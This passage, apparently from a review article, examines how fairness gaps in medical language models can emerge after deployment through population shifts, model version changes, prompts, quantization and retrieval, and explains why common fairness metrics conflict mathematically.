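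When only the period differed, the mismatched models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, and the rest were mostly ties. When the region differed, they lost 88% and won 1%, and the results were almost the same when the type of user differed. The penalty for time may look small because the two models being compared shared much of their training data, while the models compared for region and user type did not. The conversations weren't medical, and users were grouped by how early and how heavily they used the chatbot, not by who they were. A count of wins also doesn't show how much worse the losing answers were. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that broad training protects a tuned model from a change of users.

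A hospital can also adapt a general model to its own records by adjusting the prompt. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The team, which includes Kellogg and three co-authors of the oversight paper, built it on GPT-4.1-mini without retraining the model. On 263 older notes, the system's F1 score was 0.92 for current side effects and 0.91 for past ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses real cases or reports false ones. The team then ran the system silently on 884 new notes from May to July 2025, and the scores fell to 0.72 and 0.79.

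Part of that drop may come from how the team measured it. They had chosen the best of several configurations by its results on the same 263 notes, which inflates the earlier score. The later scores also pool three kinds of label, while the earlier ones cover detection alone. But each kind had scored at least 0.91 on the older notes, so pooling probably explains little of the drop. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to a different mix of cases, new note templates and different documentation habits, but they did not test these causes separately. The scores also combine all patients, so they can't show whether performance fell more for one group than another.

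Medical knowledge changes too, and a model's knowledge does not update by itself. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which a newer clinical guideline had replaced an older one. GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15%. Accuracy generally declined as the guidelines became more recent, and it did so gradually instead of dropping suddenly at the date the models' training data ended.

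Guan and colleagues tested all the guidelines at one time rather than following a model for years, but the pattern suggests that a model left in service will give outdated advice more often as guidelines change. This could open a fairness gap if the new guidelines mostly concern one group's care. For example, if most of the revisions in a given year were about pregnancy, most of the resulting errors would affect pregnant patients. This is only an inference, because the benchmark did not compare groups of patients.

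Kellogg and colleagues are therefore right that a change in patients doesn't guarantee decay in a language model. But a hospital that stopped checking would be assuming that no decay will occur, and the cancer study gives good reason not to assume that. Kellogg and colleagues also expect models to behave differently across populations, which matters more for fairness than their argument about decay. If a clinic begins to serve a population that the model handles badly, a gap appears in that clinic's notes, whether or not the model has decayed in any technical sense.

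### Monitoring a capability instead of a task

Kellogg and colleagues illustrate their proposed framework with an invented hospital that uses one model to summarize hospital stays, visit notes and discharge instructions. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each kind of summary, but too rarely to see a pattern. When the hospital looks at all three kinds together, it finds that the model leaves things out whenever the input is too long, and one fix helps all three. The framework has not been tested in a trial.

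The idea is attractive for fairness monitoring because the groups at risk are often small. Suppose a model normally omits an important symptom from 3% of summaries, but from 6% of those for patients who speak Vietnamese. If each of the three tasks produces 100 summaries a month for these patients, each will have about six omissions, where three would be normal. Chance alone would produce six or more in about one month in twelve, so the count from a single task would not raise an alarm. Across all three tasks there would be about 18 omissions instead of nine, and chance would produce 18 or more in only about one month in 200.

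Pooling tasks can also hide a gap. If the model omitted pain more often from women's discharge instructions than from men's, but less often from women's visit notes, the combined figure might show no difference. A hospital would also need to check each task separately, at least occasionally. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations that no human checks, need their own monitoring, and that a fix for one task may not work for another. They also want every measure for every capability broken down by patient group, without which pooling the tasks would not help reveal bias.

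### New patients and new languages

Of the ways fairness gaps can open after release, a change in who comes to the clinic has the best evidence in conventional models, including the jump from 19 to 136 at Vanderbilt. It is also plausible for medical language models. In the eating-disorder study by McCalla and colleagues, the racial gap in depression diagnoses appeared only in ambiguous cases. In a clinic where one case in ten is ambiguous, the gap across all patients would be 3.7 points. If the clinic started taking harder referrals and three in ten cases were ambiguous, the gap would grow to 11 points, even though the model would respond to each case exactly as before.

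Researchers have partly measured how language can open these gaps. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five medical visits in which a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician talked through an interpreter, with 20 deliberate interpreting errors in the script. They played the recordings to two commercial AI scribes. One scribe's notes contained 11 of the errors and the other's contained 12.

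Most of these errors came from interpreting the patient's words. One scribe's notes included eight of the ten errors in interpreting the patient and three of the ten in interpreting the clinician. The other scribe's notes included all ten patient errors and two clinician errors. In one scene, the patient said in Spanish that they did not hear well, and the interpreter left it out. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", which turned an omission into a false statement. But the scribes could sometimes correct the interpreter. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, one scribe included it anyway, apparently because it had picked up the original Spanish.

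Twenty scripted errors are too few to estimate rates precisely, and the proportion that gets through does not show how often real interpreters make mistakes. Rabotin and colleagues also tested the scribes only once, in August 2025, so they found a weakness but could not measure drift. The weakness could open a new gap if a hospital began to serve more patients who need interpreters, or switched to a less careful interpreting service. Errors would then increase in those patients' notes but not in other patients' notes.

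Accents could have a similar effect. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from a working group of the UK medicines regulator, describes a hypothetical tool that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech. Its developers train it on native English speakers from one region, and in national use it wrongly flags people with other accents and dialects as impaired. The example is plausible, but it is not based on measurements from a real tool.

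### Changes in the record itself

The way clinicians and machines record patients may change even if the patients stay the same. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a case from breast screening in which a software update to the X-ray equipment tripled the rate at which an AI system recalled women for further tests, although the AI itself had not changed. For language models, the nearest measurement comes from the cancer study, where new templates and documentation habits may explain part of the lower scores. A new template could affect one group more than another if, for example, only clinics in poorer districts adopted it. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends distinguishing these local changes from a provider's updates to the model, because they may need different monitoring.

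Stigmatising phrases are another plausible source of bias. A clinician who writes that a patient "claims" to be in pain casts doubt on the patient, and a language model that reads the note uses that wording as input when it writes its own text. Models can copy what a record contains, as they did with patients' own pain ratings in the pilot by Young and Matthews. They might repeat a clinician's doubts just as readily, but the pilot doesn't settle this because a pain rating is a number rather than an attitude. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a related failure in which a rare fragment of text, repeated many times in one patient's notes, triggers biased language in the summary.

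If such phrases became more common in the records of one group, a model's output about that group could worsen even though the model had not changed. The same could happen if a hospital gave a model access to older records for the first time. In both cases the model would repeat a bias that began with people, but the bias would now appear in a new document about the patient, with no sign of its source.

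Model-written notes could also contribute to drift, because later models use them. Rotalinti and colleagues describe how a deployed system can alter the data it later depends on. For example, an early sepsis warning leads to early treatment, which changes the patient's condition, the tests doctors order and the link between the two. An AI scribe could alter the record more directly because it writes the notes.

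Suppose an AI scribe adds a false drug allergy to 1% of notes for native English speakers and 4% for everyone else, and a second model summarises each patient's last five notes. When the hospital first installs the scribe, clinicians have written all five notes, and the summaries contain no allergies invented by the scribe. Once the scribe has written all five, about 5% of native speakers and 18% of other patients have at least one false allergy in those notes. If the summary includes every allergy it finds, the gap between the groups grows from three percentage points per note to almost 14 per summary.

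Neither model has changed in this example, and retesting either one would give the same result as when the hospital bought it. The real gap would probably be smaller, because clinicians correct some drafts and a summary may leave out an allergy that appears only once. The gap could also last longer than five visits if a clinician copies the false allergy into the patient's permanent allergy list.

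## Changes to the model, its version and its settings

A gap between patient groups can also open because the model has changed, even if the hospital has done nothing. When a hospital rents a language model, the provider runs it. The hospital's software sends each request to the provider with a model name, and the provider decides which version that name refers to. Young and Matthews point out that most bias audits test commercial models this way, without fixing the version, so their results describe whatever the provider was serving at the time.

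### Version drift and product drift

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes version drift from product drift. Version drift occurs when a provider changes how it serves a model but the name still refers to the same model. For example, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Product drift occurs when a provider replaces, redirects or retires the model that a name refers to. For example, Google announced on 8 October 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so software that requested the older model kept working but used the newer one.

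Product drift is easier to follow than version drift because providers publish dates for it, which they seldom do for version drift. OpenAI states in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model, but it gives no dates.

Facchini reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou questioned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences between the two months in how the models handled mathematics, computer code and sensitive questions. A later study tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managers' decisions and found that an early and a late version gave largely the same answers. These results are now old, and neither study tested whether an earlier audit of the model still held.

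### The same model name, a year later

Facchini tested that directly, but with investment decisions, not medical care. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then answered whether to invest and how many euros. The founder's name signalled gender and one of six origins, and the founder had attended either an elite or a less prestigious university in the United States, Britain or China. There were 216 versions of the founder, and each model answered every version 25 times per run. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

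Facchini tested four models in 2025, and only one was still available under the same name a year later. It was a version of GPT-4.1 with its release date in the identifier. Providers offer such dated versions to customers who want a model to stay the same. The prompts were identical in both years, but the joint pattern of nine measured effects of the founder's gender, origin and university changed (p = 0.005).

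Some of the shifts were large. In 2025 the model offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than founders with white American names, but in 2026 it offered them no more. The extra amount for an elite degree fell from €16,950 to €12,966. The premium for women changed little, from 0.18 to 0.22 standard deviations, and Facchini could rule out a change as large as 0.20 standard deviations.

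However, no single effect passed the strictest test. Each run produced 5,400 answers but used only 36 founder names, six for each origin. If a model responds unusually to one French name, asking about that name thousands of times reveals nothing more about French founders in general. The strictest test therefore treats the names, rather than the answers, as the sample, and corrects for testing nine effects. For the French names, the p-value was 0.015 before that correction and 0.131 after it. A joint test combines all nine shifts, so it can detect a change even when no single effect is clear, but it can't show which shifts are real.

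Ordinary fluctuation is another possible explanation. When Facchini tested GPT-4.1 again five weeks after the second run, none of the nine effects had detectably changed, which suggests that the difference over the year was more than noise. But over the same five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's premium for an elite degree rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, a change that passed the strict test. Facchini repeated each model only once, so the study can't show how much such effects normally vary between runs.

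The cause of the change in GPT-4.1 is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or replaced it without saying so, and it's impossible to tell which from the outputs alone. In 2025, Facchini's software didn't record which model had answered, so the attribution to GPT-4.1 is based on the code that sent the requests.

Facchini's study is evidence about how long a measurement of a model stays accurate. It gives a hospital reason to doubt that a dated model name guarantees stable behaviour, but it can't show how much a gap in triage or pain relief would change in a year. Facchini doesn't claim that favouring elite graduates is unfair, since a degree may be relevant to an investor.

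### When the provider replaces the model

Facchini also compared each of the four 2025 models with the successor its provider offered in 2026. The joint pattern of effects differed in all four pairs. Only the two OpenAI models were tested on the same day, so a year of version drift may explain part of the difference in the other three pairs.

A gap can grow in one decision while shrinking in another, as happened between two DeepSeek models. The older model funded elite graduates seven percentage points more often than other founders, and the newer one funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, though, the extra amount for elite graduates fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who tracked only the size of the investments would have reported that the gap had shrunk by more than two-thirds.

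The direction of the effect was much more stable than its size. Elite graduates received more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers. Facchini argues that such a bias is shared by a whole class of models, probably because they learn from similar data, but that an audit result applies only to one model on one date. The eating-disorder study by McCalla and colleagues fits this argument, since all ten of its configurations gave Black patients higher odds of a depression diagnosis. A hospital that finds a gap in one model should therefore not assume that a replacement will remove it or keep it the same size.

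Facchini developed this theory after collecting the data for both comparisons, so the comparisons are consistent with it but do not test it independently.

### How much warning providers give

Facchini read the public documentation and contracts of five providers and of Together AI, the company that hosted the DeepSeek models. For models in general release, the stated notice before retirement ranged from none to six months.

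| Provider or host | Stated notice | What happened to the model tested in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | GPT-4.1: three months' notice |
| Mistral | Six months | Mistral Large: three months' notice |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No model tested in 2025 |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is documented |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about three and a half months' notice |

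Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice for only two providers, OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay stable, and the notice periods are in documentation that providers can edit at any time. One person coded these documents, with help from a language model. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate better terms than the public ones.

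### GPT-5 on emergency cases

The closest medical evidence on product drift comes from *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-5 on 500 physician-validated emergency cases. The cases had the same format as those in the team's earlier emergency study, this time with 32 social identities. GPT-5's decisions varied with identity at least as much as GPT-4o's, and it seemed worse on several measures. It rated patients from several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them.

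GPT-5 flagged patients with several LGBTQIA+ identities for mental health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o had flagged comparable groups in about 41% to 73% of cases. A clinic that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would have seen a large rise in these referrals even if its patients had not changed.

That rise does not necessarily mean a wider fairness gap, because the gap also depends on how often the model flags everyone else. The gap would be 40 percentage points if GPT-5 flagged 60% of patients with no stated identity, but only five if it flagged 95%. Either way, sexual orientation alone does not justify screening every such patient who comes to an emergency department.

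### Are newer models fairer?

Young and Matthews suggested that newer training methods had removed the most direct bias, and their results on pain treatment support that. Results from studies that compare successive models are more mixed.

Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, asked 12 models to invent "diverse" people, 10,000 per model, each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and interest. They then measured how strongly identity predicted social position, for example whether the model gave certain jobs mostly to one ethnic group. Their measure was based on Cramér's V:

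V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far a table of two attributes, such as ethnicity and occupation, departs from what we would expect if they were unrelated. The number of people is n, and k and r are the numbers of categories in the two attributes. V ranges from 0, for no association, to 1, for the strongest possible association. The researchers rescaled V to allow for tables of different sizes, and on the new scale a score above 1 counts as very high.

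The average score fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the score for ethnicity and occupation rose from 0.80 to 1.37, but the score for gender and social class fell from 0.54 to 0.40 even though the average rose. Inventing people is very different from treating patients, and some of these associations exist in the real population.

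In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models newer than GPT-4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, write 36,000 patient cases covering 18 conditions. They then compared the patients' race and gender with US statistics. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. The published figure for GPT-4 was 15 points. They didn't rerun GPT-4 with the same prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign of progress on race. On gender, o3-mini was off by more than 20 points for ten of the 18 conditions, while GPT-4 was off by that much for 12, which is at most a slight improvement.

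The evidence from open models is somewhat more favourable. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) scored three generations each of four model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of eight percentage points from one generation to the next, about 3.6 times as much as in the researchers' simulation of chance. Of these changes, 47.5% were for the worse, and fairness scores changed the most.

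One of the two fairness tests uses questions that invite a stereotyped answer. Across the four families, the average score on it rose from 41% in the first generation to 58% in the third. The average hardly changed (54% and 55%) on the other test, in which the model chooses between paired sentences. Progress on the first test was also unreliable, as Qwen's score rose from 41% to 65% and then fell back to 43%. The models were small and the tests were modified versions, and a higher score may partly reflect better reading comprehension.

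Some newer models are fairer than older ones on some measures, but this isn't always so. GPT-4o was fairer than GPT-3.5 in the tests with invented people, but the later models lost that improvement. A hospital therefore can't use a model's release date as evidence about its bias, and an upgrade that improves medical accuracy may still widen a gap between groups.

### System instructions

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers avoids both version drift and product drift, because only the hospital can change that model. The hospital's own settings can still change the model's outputs, as they can when a hospital rents a model. Such changes do not always affect fairness. In the pain study by Young and Matthews, the rate of high-dose recommendations varied enormously between configurations, but no difference by race or sex remained after full correction.

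System instructions are standing text that the hospital's software places before every request, such as "You are drafting replies for a heart clinic." They may also contain facts about the patient. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models with 50 identities to see whether it matters if a user's identity appears in the system instructions or in the user's own message.

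In the first experiment, the models described each of the 50 groups to users of each identity. The researchers measured how much the negativity of the descriptions varied with the user's identity. Negativity varied more when the identity was in the system instructions in every model except GPT-4o mini, where there was practically no difference.

In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, some of them about access to health care. Neumann and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Most models departed further from their usual ranking when the system instructions, rather than the user's message, stated the user's identity. In an organ transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message said that the user was Black. When the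 system instructions said that the user was Black, it ranked them A, C, B, D and answered in an imitation of Black American speech. Only B and C swapped places, which is one of the six pairs, so τ between the two rankings is 0.67.

Some of this difference may come from an extra instruction rather than from position. The system version also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. The practical lesson for a hospital is much the same, since a well-meant instruction to tailor replies to a patient's background could have a similar effect. The identity in this experiment belonged to the person asking, not to the patients being ranked.

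Instructions can also reduce bias, though the medical evidence is weak. Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, added race and gender to medical exam questions and compared how often a small DeepSeek model answered correctly for each group. The largest gap between groups fell from 13 percentage points to nine when the prompt told the model to check its answer against other identities. But the model answered only 19% of the questions correctly without that prompt and 21% with it, while guessing among four options would get 25%. Gaps in a model this inaccurate are a poor guide to the gaps in one that a clinic would use.

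Instructing a model to avoid bias can also make the bias worse. Facchini cites a housing study in which telling a model to ignore content related to discrimination widened a racial gap. Success with one problem also doesn't carry over to another. In the GPT-5 retest, Omar and colleagues found that a single added prompt cut the rate at which the model accepted an invented medical detail from 65% to about 8%, but this result concerns factual errors, not differences between patients.

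### Reasoning mode

Many models can write out intermediate steps before answering, and the operator can often turn this reasoning on or adjust how much the model does. Studies outside medicine have reached conflicting conclusions about whether it reduces bias, though it could give the model a chance to set a stereotype aside.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a test of implicit bias, which measures associations between words instead of asking directly about social groups. It reports that turning on reasoning weakened social bias in some model families but left associations unrelated to social groups intact. One explanation in the paper is that reasoning draws the answer towards values that developers emphasised in training.

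*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), however, found that asking models to reason step by step changed the gender bias in their answers only superficially, and that reductions in one setting didn't carry over to others. Models sometimes invented context to support a biased answer. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that bias can build up during reasoning, but that turning reasoning off made performance worse. The length of the reasoning was a poor predictor of bias, so a hospital can't solve the problem by limiting how long a model reasons.

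Docking and colleagues found the two reasoning models no more representative overall than GPT-4 had been in published results. They also read the reasoning behind 20 of DeepSeek-R1's invented patients. The model had said that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group without using any figures. This may be how it greatly exaggerated a modest real difference, but 20 cases are too few to establish that. The study also can't isolate the effect of the reasoning setting, because it compared different models rather than one model with reasoning on and off.

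Ji and colleagues varied the prompt within one model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in correct answers from 13 to 10 percentage points, but accuracy was again worse than guessing. This gives a hospital little basis for predicting whether its own gaps would widen or narrow if it changed the reasoning mode.

### Lower precision

Computers usually store each of a model's weights as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds the weights to eight or four bits, which reduces the memory they need to a half or a quarter. The smaller size appeals to hospitals that run a model on their own hardware, but the rounding also changes the model's answers.

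*mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on two medical decisions, using real hospital records. The researchers asked four small open models whether a patient needed immediate emergency care and whether an inpatient should receive opioids. Each record appeared once without race or gender and in 12 versions that stated both. The researchers' fairness score combines five measures of how the models' probabilities differed between versions, and a score of 1 means no detectable unfairness.

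Compressing the models from 16 bits to eight raised the fairness score in all eight combinations of model and task. At four bits, the score was higher than at 16 in six combinations and lower in two. The researchers suggest that rounding may disrupt stereotypes that the model has learned. Another possible explanation is that the score penalises only statistically significant differences, so compression could raise it by making the answers noisier and the differences harder to detect. Several of the models were also hardly better than chance at 16 bits, and a model can treat all patients equally without being useful, for example by answering "yes" for every one.

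Outside medicine, however, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that compression tended to slightly increase stereotyping and unfairness in the text that models wrote, especially when the compression was aggressive. The study tested four models at seven compression settings. One test used questions whose text did not contain the answer, and scored how much the model relied on stereotypes from 0 (not at all) to 100. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 3.8 to 7.0 with one four-bit method and to 13.0 at three bits. Qwen 2.5 14B's score stayed at 2.2 even at three bits.

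The four-bit compression method slightly raised Llama's score on a general knowledge test, from 63% to 65%, but nearly doubled its stereotyping score. An engineer who checked only the compressed model's accuracy would have approved it.

### How much of the record the model reads

Adappanavar and colleagues found a much larger effect when they shortened the record. Fairness scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.92 when the models received the full clinical information, but from 0 to 0.33 when they received only the patient's age and main complaint. The scores fell in every combination of model and task. This agrees with the eating-disorder study, where racial differences appeared only in ambiguous cases.

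A hospital could give the model less information about patients without thinking of this as a change to the model. For example, it might send less of each record to save money, or move the model from the ward to the front desk, where staff know only why the patient has come.

Further training on local records had less predictable effects. Tuning the four models on examples of the two decisions raised accuracy in all eight combinations of model and decision, but it raised the fairness score in four and lowered it in the other four.

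### Retrieval sources

Many medical systems search a collection of documents and give the model the most relevant passages along with the question. This step, called retrieval, can introduce bias because the patient's identity becomes part of the search. Ji and colleagues found that changing the race or gender mentioned in a medical question changed some of the documents retrieved. Without any attempt to reduce bias, the overlap (documents in common divided by all documents found) ranged from 61% to 76%. At 70% overlap, two versions of a question that each retrieve 15 passages share about 12.

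Different documents don't necessarily lead to worse answers. When the researchers increased the number of passages from 10 to 20, the overlap fell slightly, but the gaps in correct answers narrowed by two to three percentage points. They suggest that a wider range of documents reduced the bias.

*Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* compares GPT-4o mini with and without retrieval on 300 pairs of medical questions that differed in gender and 300 that differed in ethnicity. Retrieval raised accuracy from about 70% to the low or middle 70s and created no significant differences between groups. However, with 300 questions in each version, the statistical test would not have detected a gap smaller than about seven percentage points. The questions also had one correct answer whatever the patient's identity, which leaves less room for bias than an open request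 for advice.

A hospital changes its document collection whenever it adds a guideline or a local protocol, but neither study changed the contents of a collection over time. If a hospital's collection still contained a discredited race-based formula for kidney function, retrieval could supply that formula to a model that would not otherwise have used it.

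## Fairness measures and which outputs they fit

The same outputs can be equal between groups on one fairness measure and unequal on another, so whether an update or a new setting has widened a gap depends on the measure. In the surgical models, the gap between men and women grew in accuracy but shrank in calibration. A hospital therefore has to choose its measures before it takes a baseline, and with some combinations it cannot expect a gap of zero on every measure.

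### Measures for yes-or-no answers and risk scores

Researchers developed most fairness measures for programs that give a yes-or-no answer or a risk score. A language model gives a yes-or-no answer when it classifies a patient as needing an urgent appointment or not. In the formulas below, Y is 1 if the patient has the condition, Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the patient, and each is 0 otherwise. G is the patient's group, A or B. P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "among patients with".

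Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means that the model flags the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity means that a model gives an output equally often in each group. A hospital can check it without knowing who was really ill. It suits content that every patient should get, such as discharge instructions about whom to call if symptoms get worse. It misleads when need differs between groups. Sickle cell disease is much more common in Black patients than in white patients, so a model that suggested testing for it equally often in both groups would suggest it for too few Black patients or too many white patients.

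*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) recommends conditional statistical parity for some uses. This is a narrower version of statistical parity that compares only patients who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as their other illnesses.

Equal opportunity means equal sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the model flags:

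P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equal opportunity requires a model to detect the same share of true cases in every group. This measure fits a flag for a possible heart attack, where the worst error is to miss one. It is a poor fit for psychiatric referrals because it does not account for people who were referred unnecessarily.

Measuring equal opportunity also depends on who gets a diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients in each group are ill, and the model flags 80 in group A but only 60 in group B. Doctors eventually diagnose everyone in group A. In group B they diagnose the 60 flagged patients and 15 of the other 40. The records then contain 75 ill patients in group B, 60 of them flagged, so the measured sensitivity is 80% in both groups. The gap doesn't appear in the records because 25 ill patients in group B never got a diagnosis.

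Equalised odds adds a second requirement, an equal false-positive rate, which is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Equalised odds, which compares sensitivity and false-positive rates between groups, fits a program that scans patients' messages for suicide risk, since a missed case can lead to a death and a false alarm can bring an unwanted intervention. It misleads when someone averages the gaps in the two rates into one number, the "average odds difference". If sensitivity is ten points lower in group B and the false-positive rate is ten points higher, the model serves group B worse on both, yet the average is zero. Matos and colleagues advise against equalised odds for this kind of reason and prefer to see the two rates side by side.

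Predictive parity concerns the patients whom the model has flagged. It means that the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are really ill, is the same in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Equal positive predictive value across groups suits a flag that leads to a biopsy, because a clinician can then give the flag the same weight for every patient. It is a bad measure for screening, where the main concern is missed cases. A model that flags 20 patients in a group, 10 of them ill, has a positive predictive value of 50% even if it misses another 190 ill patients in that group.

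Calibration within groups applies to a risk score, S. Among patients with a score of 20%, about 20% should turn out to be ill, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Calibration matters when clinicians compare a score with a fixed threshold. Matos and colleagues give the example of heart disease, where guidelines recommend starting treatment at set levels of risk such as 7.5%. If a model writes "low risk" instead of a percentage, a similar check can count how many of the patients it called low risk later became ill.

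A well-calibrated score may still not be useful, however. If 10% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease, a model could give every patient in group A a score of 10% and every patient in group B a score of 20%. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a treatment threshold of 15%, everyone in group B would receive treatment and nobody in group A would.

### Why the measures conflict

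Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and the disease rates are again 10% and 20%. A model has a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 50% in both groups.

In group A, the model flags 80 of the 100 ill patients. Half of its flags are wrong, so it also flags 80 of the 900 healthy patients, or 8.9%. In group B, it flags 160 of the 200 ill patients. Half of its flags are wrong here too, so it also flags 160 of the 800 healthy patients, or 20%.

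| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (demographic parity) | 16% | 32% | 16 points |
| Sensitivity (equal opportunity, and half of equalised odds) | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| False-positive rate (the other half of equalised odds) | 8.9% | 20% | 11 points |
| Positive predictive value (predictive parity) | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. With p for the disease rate, PPV for the positive predictive value and FPR for the false-positive rate, it is:

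FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

The first factor is the number of ill patients per healthy patient. Multiplying it by sensitivity gives the number of correct flags per healthy patient, and multiplying that by the middle factor gives the number of false flags per healthy patient, which is the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different p, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

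A hospital could still make the false-positive rates equal, but either sensitivity or positive predictive value would then differ between the groups. If it kept the positive predictive value at 50% and cut group B's false-positive rate to 8.9%, the model could flag only 71 of the 200 ill patients in that group, and sensitivity would fall from 80% to 36%. Alternatively, the hospital could look for a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 8.9% in both groups. A flagged patient would then have a 50% chance of disease in group A and a 69% chance in group B.

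Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. As the earlier example of a doubled disease rate showed, a model that works equally well in two groups flags a larger share of the group with more disease. The shares can match only if the model flags healthy patients as often as ill ones, so that sensitivity equals FPR. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a more general result, that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when the groups have different rates of the condition.

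### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova wrote about criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended within two years, and this difference made unequal error rates unavoidable if predictive values were equal.

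In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions for scores. The balance conditions require ill patients to have the same average score in both groups, and healthy patients to have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have the same disease rate or the score predicts perfectly.

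The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let y be the average score of ill patients and x that of healthy patients, the same in both groups. In a calibrated group, the average score of all patients equals the disease rate:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

With disease rates of 10% and 20%, this gives 0.1y + 0.9x = 0.1 and 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every ill patient must have a score of 100% and every healthy patient a score of 0%, which no real model achieves.

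These proofs apply to any way of making decisions, so a triage nurse faces the same constraint as a program. They do not establish which measure to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly make no recommendation. A vendor cannot cite the proofs to excuse unequal sensitivity, because equal sensitivity is mathematically possible.

The conflict between measures also disappears when the groups have equal disease rates. This is true in tests that give a model the same cases under different identities, because each group then has exactly the same illnesses. A model could have a gap of zero on every measure in such a test, so the conflict can't explain any gap that does appear.

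How serious the conflict is depends on how accurate the model is. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that, for a score that is calibrated overall, the weighted sum of miscalibration and imbalance between the groups equals:

mean squared error × (group B's share of ill patients − group B's share of healthy patients)

In the example, group B contains 67% of the ill patients and 47% of the healthy ones, a difference of about 0.20. Multiplying this difference by the mean squared error of 0.08 gives a total of 0.016, and a model with half the error would have half the total. A fairness adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another. Because the sum is signed, a bias against group B on one measure can cancel a bias in its favour on another, so the total can be small even when the individual gaps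 are large.

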